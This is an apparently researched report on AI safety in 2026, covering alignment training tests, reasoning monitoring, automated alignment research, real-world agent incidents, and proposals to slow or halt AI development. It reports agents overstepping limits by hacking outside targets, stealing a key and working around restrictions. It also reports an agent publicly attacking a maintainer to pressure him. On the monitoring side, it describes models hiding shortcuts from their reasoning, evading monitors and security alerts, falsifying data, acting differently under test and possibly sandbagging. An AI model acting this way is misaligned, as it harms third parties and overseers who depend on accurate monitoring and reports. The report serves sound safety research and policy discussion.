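The developers' plans rely on training models to behave well, reading the models' reasoning to check that the training worked, and having AI find better safety methods before models become much smarter. Researchers tested all three in 2026. Several models also misbehaved on the real internet that year, in situations that nobody had designed to test alignment.

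### Training models to behave well

Developers often train a model to behave well by having another AI score its actions against a written specification and rewarding high scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, explains that Astra also worked through many examples of how the rules apply in real situations.

Training can only score behaviour in situations that come up during training. Suppose a model loses points whenever it deletes a customer's files without asking. It might learn to ask before doing anything drastic, or only before deleting files. Both lessons earn the same score if deleting files is the only drastic action that comes up in training, but only the first would lead the model to ask before closing the customer's account. Something similar may explain why the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into computers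 but kept to their rule against manipulating people.

The most useful tests therefore involve situations that the training didn't include. OpenAI ran several of these tests on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the models' usual safeguards. The table shows how often each model misbehaved.

| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| An automated reviewer has blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
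| The system has denied access or shown a warning | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking problem has an unauthorised shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office work has ambiguous instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| A message board urges the agent to act improperly | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI built the tests with the blocked command and the denied access after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have been trained on them. OpenAI designed the hacking test after the Hugging Face incident and didn't create matching training exercises. The improvements on these tests are large and are good evidence that Astra's training carried over to new situations.

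OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Astra's rate is still about 630 serious flags per million tasks. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute was less encouraging. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the rules prohibited it more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 in 500. Astra is evidently much better at obeying stated rules than obvious unstated ones. It usually understood the problem, since its reasoning often discussed whether an action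 was within the rules before it went ahead. The training was supposed to fix this weakness, because developers can't write a rule for every situation.

Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. But at the highest setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in about half of the samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment. The online review *GPT-6 Astra* argues that some of the apparent improvement may be a warning sign.

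OpenAI partly addressed this by excluding every replayed task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this filter would miss any test awareness that didn't appear in the written reasoning.

### Reading the reasoning

Reasoning monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour that training misses. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a program so that it passes ten tests, and the model can't find the bug. The model could cheat by making the program recognise those tests and print the expected answers. It would probably mention this in its reasoning, where a second AI could spot it.

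This works only if the model has no incentive to leave the idea out of its written reasoning. Pachocki explains that training that rewards results and ignores the reasoning gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. If developers penalised the sentence about cheating, the model could either stop cheating or stop writing the sentence. As long as cheating is still rewarded, leaving out the sentence is easier. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from customers mainly to protect that reasoning from this kind of pressure.

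*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the company's full safety report, which adds that signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If shortcuts rose by the same amount, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number the model admitted to would have fallen from 89 to 80, so anyone who relied on its reasoning alone would have thought it was taking fewer shortcuts when it was taking more.

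The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any product. But in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning cheating.

A model's reasoning may become less informative even if developers avoid training it directly. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on its reasoning, yet that reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's does. Pachocki says this is partly because models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models can also do more without writing any reasoning, and they are getting better at controlling what they write.

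Researchers measure this control by giving a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 obeyed 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Cheng points out that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, controls its reasoning even better, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

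But Astra doesn't seem able to hide reasoning that it needs. The trivia question required little thought, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could work through a hard problem inside text about something else. OpenAI also told Astra to commit sabotage secretly in a simulated copy of the company's systems. A strict monitor that could see Astra's reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. The company's everyday monitoring did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided setting off the alert that summons the security team.

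Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch, because a wrong answer looks much the same whether or not the model was trying. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra did this covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it". This is a serious gap because tests of dangerous abilities work only if the model does its best. In most of these experiments, though, OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so the results are much better evidence of its abilities than of what it would choose to do.

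### Handing the research to AI

If training is unreliable and monitoring is getting weaker, developers need better safety methods quickly. They hope AI will find them because, as Carlsmith explains in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides the best evidence that AI can do some of this work. They gave teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, ten faults to correct in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that get around a model's refusals. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

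The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed. If a model is honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half of the 60-point gap. Each fault had several benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean so that an agent couldn't score well by improving one result and neglecting the rest. Closing 81% of one gap and 1% of another gives a score of √(0.81 × 0.01), or 9%, while an ordinary average would be 41%.

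Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that its agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements also appeared on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each on methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

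Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't quite fair. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and kept the best, whose score was probably partly luck. The fixes also made all ten models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check for lost abilities missed this because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Some agents cheated, in about 2.4% of attempts, mostly by retraining the same model and hoping for a luckier score.

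A smaller experiment came closer to the companies' goal of having one model align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is impressive, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models were almost equally capable. Aligning a far more capable model would be much harder.

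Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which nine agents worked on training a model without the correct labels. After 800 hours and about $18,000, they had recovered 97% of the performance that the correct labels would have added. Like the ten faults, this problem came with a score that measured the agents' progress.

### Judging the research

Much of alignment research has no such score. Nobody can look up whether a model secretly has a dangerous goal, or how a system that doesn't exist yet will behave, so someone has to judge which research is worth doing and which results to believe.

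In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can make one of these judgements. They used Claude to write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to rate them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then rate them again. They used the ratings the researchers were most confident about to assemble 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored clearly higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. *TASTE* estimates that other human researchers would do so 77% of the time.

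Guessing would get 46 of the 92 pairs right on average, and chance could easily move that by nine or ten. Fable 5 got about 55, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. With so few pairs, it is hard to tell which models are better. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of what AI agents can do, so that strength doesn't seem to have carried over to this task.

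The human standard is also unreliable, since the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The researchers and Fable 5 might both do better with more time. Fable 5 also got 69% right when the two proposals addressed different questions, so the gap may not last.

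The companies' plans depend more on judging research well than on producing it. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so ideas and experiments will soon be plentiful. But a thousand proposals are no better than one if the person or AI choosing among them is only guessing. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that, in AI research generally, agents without a reliable way to reject bad ideas may just produce flawed research on a larger scale. The most important judgement is the company's final decision about whether its next model is safe enough to build or use, because a mistake there could be catastrophic.

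*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such a mistake could happen even if no AI were trying to deceive anyone. Researchers would combine many results into one estimate of how safe the next system is, and the errors in those results may be related. Suppose five studies conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance is still 20%. The paper points out that AI agents are likely to share mistakes because they share weights and training data.

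For now, people still do most of the judging. Fortune reported that OpenAI's staff decide which ideas and results to pursue and hand over very little high-level planning to AI. That is sensible, but they also have to understand what they are judging. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled sets of changes, and researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression. As AI produces more research, it becomes harder for people to check it without AI's help.

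### Misbehaviour on the real internet

The OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had been working on very difficult problems from a hacking benchmark. AISI soon had a similar incident during its own tests. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran AI agents 122 times on two hacking challenges, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

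AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do. Ten runs in 122 is therefore a poor guide to how often customers' agents go wrong, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI asking people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". But nobody had asked the models to attack outsiders, and a well-aligned model wouldn't need a filter to stop it from doing so. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that its security team discovered the problem on 28 July, after noticing unusual data transfers out of its systems. By then the activity had been going on for about three days.

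In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic has also pointed to an incident outside testing. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

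Most of these agents seem to have been trying too hard to finish a task. OpenAI also finds that misbehaviour in its coding work usually comes from eagerness and a loose reading of instructions. The top severity level on its monitor is for actions that are part of a wider misaligned plan, and the company has never found a genuine case. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to. These results are some evidence that current models aren't secretly plotting against their developers, though monitors could miss a plan that a model never wrote down.

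A model that misbehaves only when it thinks it is in a simulation can still do real damage, because it may be wrong. In AISI's tests, Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes noticed real flaws in the simulation. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then took unauthorised actions.

### Why good results may not last

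The evidence supports using present models for many purposes if people limit what the models can access and monitor what they do. Better training has made the models misbehave less often, and people have usually been able to notice and repair the damage when they do. But some of that safety comes from the models' lack of skill. In one test, Astra and Sol both secretly leaked confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them more clumsily. OpenAI noted that Astra was no less inclined to hide them. A more capable model with the same inclination would be harder to catch.

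Monitoring has a similar problem, because it works best on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and each generation of models has fewer of these. OpenAI cites AISI tests suggesting that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Pachocki hopes to make up for this with monitors that examine a model's internal activity, but OpenAI isn't certain that such methods will keep up as models improve.

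Automated research may slow down when developers need it most. Chen and colleagues' agents could test a method in half an hour because the faults showed up quickly. More dangerous faults might appear only after an agent has worked on its own for days. If each test took three days, a team of five agents would need 90 days to try 150 methods. Feedback on a model's capabilities is often easier to get, so capabilities could improve faster than alignment. Some faults will also be new, and someone will have to write a benchmark for them before agents can work on improving the score.

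OpenAI expects that if its models' reasoning keeps becoming less informative, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept a decline in monitoring beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. The system card doesn't specify the limit.

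## Plans to delay superintelligence or build something else

If monitoring keeps getting weaker as models improve, developers will need either more time than the race allows or a kind of AI that is easier to control. Several groups have worked out plans for one or the other. These plans should meet the same standard of evidence as the companies' plans, because a badly designed delay could lead to a faster and more dangerous race, and people whom advanced AI might have cured will die during any delay.

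### Plan A: a deal to wait until 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, is a 90-page story in which the US and China agree to hold back superintelligence for about ten years. In the story, it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The AI Futures Project calls the story a recommendation, not a prediction. The lead author, Thomas Larsen, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

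The story goes through these steps:

1. In 2029 both countries declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training. People can go on using existing models.
2. In 2030 training resumes in audited data centres. Companies publish their training methods and code, but keep the finished models and their customers' conversations private.
3. Until 2035 models improve mainly because companies add computing power, within limits that both countries raise together. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.
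4. In 2035 everyone stops at AI that matches the best human experts in every field.
5. For the next five years, enormous numbers of these AIs work on alignment, while people and other AIs watch them.
6. In 2040 regulators allow work towards superintelligence to resume.

The authors prefer adding computing power to improving algorithms because people can switch off a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. Plentiful chips would also let developers choose safer methods that need more computation, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable when a more efficient design would hide it.

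Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, explains in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that nobody has to trust the expert-level AIs at first. Their data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades. He accepts that this wouldn't contain a superintelligence.

The ending needs much stronger evidence that the AIs are aligned. Once people are very sure of this, they hand over final control of things like nuclear weapons, so that no human can start a war or a coup. After that, people could no longer shut the AIs down. The authors would let the pause continue if alignment remained unsolved. But they expect the deal to become less reliable with age, so there would be pressure to accept a weak safety case before time ran out.

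### Counting the chips

Each government could check whether the other was complying, because frontier AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few factories can make. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also recommends computing power as one of the most promising things to check.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a count of the world's AI chips. Inspectors compare the chip makers' sales records with the owners' declarations. Within a year they account for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100s (the Nvidia chip used as the unit). That implies a world total of about 280 million. Roughly 1% of sales, or 2.8 million chips, can't be traced to an owner, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners had scrapped the chips. Satellite images later reveal data centres containing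 half of these. For the remaining 1.4 million, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

Alexander writes that the US could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips in audited sites. In the story itself, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Both numbers are estimates for a system that nobody has built.

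A share of the world's chips is also different from a share of China's. Before the deal, China has about 8% of the world total, or 22 million chips, and 1.5% of those would be about 340,000. But smuggled chips go to whoever wants them most. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could get 0.5% of the world's computing power, which is 1.4 million chips, or about 6% of China's total. On that estimate, the US might be able to account for only about 94% of the chips under China's control.

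Whether 1.4 million chips would be enough depends on how fast AI can improve itself. The group estimates that ten times as much computing power speeds up the final run to superintelligence about fivefold. The rest of the world would have 200 times as much computing power as the secret project, so by that estimate it would be about 40 times faster. If the world's chips could produce superintelligence in six months, the secret project would need 20 years. If they could do it in two weeks, the secret project would need about a year and a half.

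Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, argues that anyone who fears the second case should fear today's race even more, because companies now have far more chips than any secret project would. He is right, but his argument supports slowing down in general, not this particular deal. If a small project could succeed in 18 months, a ten-year pause would give it plenty of time. His co-author puts the chance of a secret project overtaking the deal, or being on course to, at around 20%.

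Publishing research makes this worse. The same co-author estimates that 38% of all progress would leak to secret projects in a usable form if companies published their methods, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. In return, outsiders would see about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, instead of almost none. Publishing is therefore reasonable if secret projects stay small.

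### When the deal breaks down

The group estimates about a 50% chance that a slowdown deal collapses or seriously degrades within ten years. That seems fair, given that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties between the US and Russia lasted for decades.

If the deal collapsed, the world could be in more danger than if there had never been a deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that computing power in the story grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought's rule of thumb is that each hundredfold increase makes the final run to superintelligence 25 times faster, so a run that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. Nobody could supervise a run that fast, and each country would be tempted to start first.

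Under a proposal called "mutually assured compute destruction", the US would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. If the deal failed, each side could destroy what the other had built since the deal began.

Forethought doubts that anyone would punish a country for cheating, because the fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would here deter the punishment. If the US cheated, China could not destroy American data centres without losing its own, and it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy. Kokotajlo replies that a government would accept this loss if it were frightened enough, and that if it weren't, the danger would probably be smaller. But a government can also be unafraid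 because it has misjudged the danger.

He also argues that each year of the deal gives both countries more to lose if it fails. This partly answers Friedman's objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a breach but can't give a country a reason to stay in the deal. However, the countries' growing prosperity also makes the threat to destroy the data centres less believable.

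Forethought would rather stop building chips and let software improve slowly. New algorithms might be harder to oversee, and they leak more easily than hardware. But a government that starts this way can add chips later, while one that starts by building chips would have to destroy very expensive equipment to change course. That is a good argument for starting with the slower option, which Kokotajlo calls a reasonable alternative.

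### Secret discoveries and bad judgement

Limits on chips would also fail if somebody found an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. A commenter on the group's announcement thinks researchers will probably find one if they remain free to share ideas, and wants a ban on spreading new discoveries. Another commenter replied that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's secret research, both governments would know about such an algorithm, and either could use it without the other finding out. A reply to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says the authors expect sudden breakthroughs that work with very little computing power to be rare. Past experience supports that expectation, but millions of expert-level AIs might find what human researchers have missed.

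Even perfect monitoring only produces evidence, which somebody has to interpret. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* observes that in the Plan A group's own accounts of failure, the alarms work but people explain them away. Regulators trust the companies too much, or a leader convinces himself that it is safe to go ahead. Kokotajlo agrees that regulators approving something dangerous is the group's "number one concern". He replies that anyone could read the published research, so rival companies and foreign governments would have the means and the motive to point out mistakes.

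Open criticism would help a lot when a company hides a problem, but much less when honest experts disagree about the same evidence. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* recommends that decision-makers commit to truthfulness, responsibility and repairing harm. These commitments are admirable, but inspectors couldn't verify them either.

### The authors' odds, and starting at home

Eli Lifland, another of the authors, compared Plan A with other responses a US government might attempt from 2029. Hamamoto reproduces his estimates, along with a range from five of the authors for how likely each response is to happen.

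| Response | Time from fully automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a "great future" | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage China's AI and use the time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Regulate American companies | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| The leading company spends its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
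| Race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland calls these rough guesses. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a well-executed version a 95% chance of a great future, more than twice Lifland's figure, partly because "well-executed" rules out many of the ways it could go wrong. Plan A could be the best of these options and still be far from safe, since Lifland's 28% chance of takeover is 280 times the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues suggested for a single system.

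Since the authors consider their preferred deal so unlikely, they have begun to look for smaller steps. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that America could regulate its own companies first. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, so this would slow them down too. The group offers four options:

- a temporary pause in improving the most advanced models
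- a rule that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish
- a ban on using any model for AI research until nine months after its training ends
- a limit on the risk that each company may create, as judged by independent assessors

The rule's nine months are about 20 times as long as the 14-day wait that Amodei introduced at Anthropic. For the risk limit, the group imagines that American regulation could reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. If three companies each spent 18 months in the dangerous period, with a risk of about 1% per company per month, the total risk would be roughly 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The group admits that this is an enormous risk by the standards of aviation. The simpler rules are more promising because an auditor can check how a company uses its computers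 without estimating the probability of extinction.

### A halt that could last decades

MIRI's researchers think Plan A goes too far towards superintelligence. The agreement they proposed in November 2025 would stop the development of more capable general AI, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing systems. A coalition led by the US and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Training GPT-4, which was released in 2023, took about 20 times as many operations as the upper limit would allow.

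Under the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, members would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared data centres, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate they would take four years to reach the training limit, and about 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which used 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

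One reader of the proposal thought the limit was a bit too low for that reason, but algorithms are improving. If the computation needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language models, the 2,000 years would shrink to about three weeks within a decade. Small clusters would benefit less, because many improvements work only at a large scale, but even a fraction of that progress could make the limit ineffective over several decades.

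MIRI's researchers therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research is harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count, because ideas can spread in conversation. The coalition would have to rely on criminal law, whistleblowers and intelligence services, and a scientist could still do banned research on paper without anyone noticing.

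Critics see any such controls as a route to authoritarian rule. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who thinks even Plan A would violate the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and privacy. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that Plan A mostly leaves home computers alone, and that consumer chips would need limits or a redesign only if production were on course to roughly double. This is a good defence of counting chips in data centres, but a much weaker one of policing research, which a halt would require and Plan A largely avoids.

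The strongest practical objection to a halt is that it might not last. If an agreement has a 50% chance of surviving each decade, it has a one in eight chance of surviving three. Plan A predicts that a shutdown would eventually collapse, and that it would produce less progress on safety than Plan A's own proposal because researchers would have only older models to study. Plan A also concedes that a halt is simpler, which would give well-meaning regulators fewer chances to ruin it, and that it might be the better plan.

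Soares replies that using AI to solve alignment would probably lead people to confident but wrong answers, so the extra progress under Plan A may not be real. He thinks Plan A could still help if it revealed enough about the danger to persuade governments to halt. The choice between the plans depends on whether it is harder to sustain a treaty or to get AI-assisted alignment right, and nobody has good evidence about either.

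A halt also needs a condition for ending it. MIRI's researchers would lift it once AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk, but scientists might never agree that it could. Some supporters hope that genetic or other enhancement will produce people clever enough to solve alignment. Kokotajlo thinks it very unlikely that enhancement could raise the whole population's intelligence within 60 years. If he is right, a halt that depends on raising it would need to last longer than most treaties have.

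### Tools that lack one dangerous ingredient

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence in one system. He would let companies build systems that are strong in one or two of these, but not all three. For example, AlphaFold is highly intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous in a narrow area, and a chatbot that only answers questions can be general and intelligent without acting on its own.

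His plan also starts with keeping track of chips. Governments would cap training at 10²⁷ operations and running a model at 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s. Companies whose systems combined all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had taken care, and safety rules would get stricter as a system came closer to combining them. The caps would stay until people knew how to control more powerful systems.

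The training cap was only about twice the largest run of 2025, so developers would pass it in about eight months if they tripled their computation each year. Aguirre's line is also easy to cross after training, because making a model autonomous takes little more than a program that sends its answers back to it as instructions and lets it use a computer. Companies already sell general models that work this way for hours. Strict liability would discourage a large American company from making a general model autonomous, but not a foreign government or a criminal who had stolen the model.

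Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, wants to remove the agency itself. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals in the world. It consists of a world model, which proposes theories about how the data came about, and an inference program, which uses those theories to give probabilities. The answer is an average over the theories, each weighted by how well the evidence supports it:

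*P*(answer | question, data) = Σ *P*(answer | question, theory) × *P*(theory | data).

Suppose a company uses this system to check the actions of an ordinary AI agent, and the agent wants to delete some files. There is a 90% chance that a backup exists, in which case the risk of serious harm is 0.1%. If there is no backup, the risk is 60%. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 6%. If the company's limit is 1%, it would block the action, while a system that considered only the most likely theory, that a backup exists, would allow it.

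A system without goals is attractive mainly because it has no reason to deceive its testers. Bengio and his colleagues also argue that extra computation should bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities, whereas an agent trained on rewards may use extra intelligence to exploit mistakes in the reward. But these are properties of the ideal design, which a real neural network only approximates, so developers would still need to show that training hadn't produced a system with its own goals.

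Someone could also turn a truthful predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would be most likely to make them rich and carrying out the answer. Bengio accepts that people would need rules and safeguards against such misuse. If the predictor is used to check other AIs, it may need to be nearly as intelligent as a superintelligence to predict what the superintelligence's plan would do. It might then be as valuable to thieves as the agent it was checking.

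Customers would probably pay for Aguirre's tools and for Bengio's advice, but many want an AI that does the work itself. A Scientist AI that makes agents safer could be sold alongside them, so it has a better chance in the market than a product that replaces agents. Both proposals are good reasons to redirect research now, but neither design would stop a competitor from building a superintelligent agent. They would remove the danger only if an agreement like Plan A or MIRI's kept everyone else from building one.

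### What governments and companies did in 2026

Support for a slowdown grew quickly in 2026. The Pacing the Frontier petition had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. As Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary. People could therefore sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was already necessary.

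Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be needed but that no company could risk starting one alone. In September, the lawmakers behind the three strongest state AI safety laws tried to break this deadlock by calling on the companies to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026). Anthropic's delay in November applied to its own models.

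After a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details, and China said in its account of the meeting that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned this. None of these announcements committed either country to declaring its chips, admitting inspectors or delaying a model.

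The dialogue could still become useful. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using it to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. American officials could also use it to offer a pause, which would test Bessent's claim that China wouldn't join one.

Any offer would have to deal with America's large lead over China in AI computing power. In Plan A, America's share of the world total falls from about 80% to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. Many Americans would see this as giving away a ten-to-one lead. Some critics Mowshowitz quotes expect China to refuse because the deal would still leave it behind. Both countries would have far more computing power than they do now, but that may not persuade officials who care mainly about which country has more.

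Kokotajlo thinks governments can change their minds quickly. He points to the Trump administration, which had opposed almost all AI regulation but in June used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. That episode ended within three weeks and concerned one company's models, so it shows that the US government can stop a release but not that it would accept foreign inspectors. In a fair number of the about 100 war games his group has run, the US and China agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a superintelligence had escaped control.

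A late change of mind would leave little time to prepare. Friedman notes that many of the systems needed to verify Plan A don't exist yet, and Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. Kokotajlo estimates that the hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion, about 1% of what America now spends on data centres in a year. Governments could pay for that work without agreeing to any slowdown. In September Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that AI research had about a 50% chance of being fully automated by the end of 2028. If that happens, equipment ordered only after the first disaster could arrive too late.
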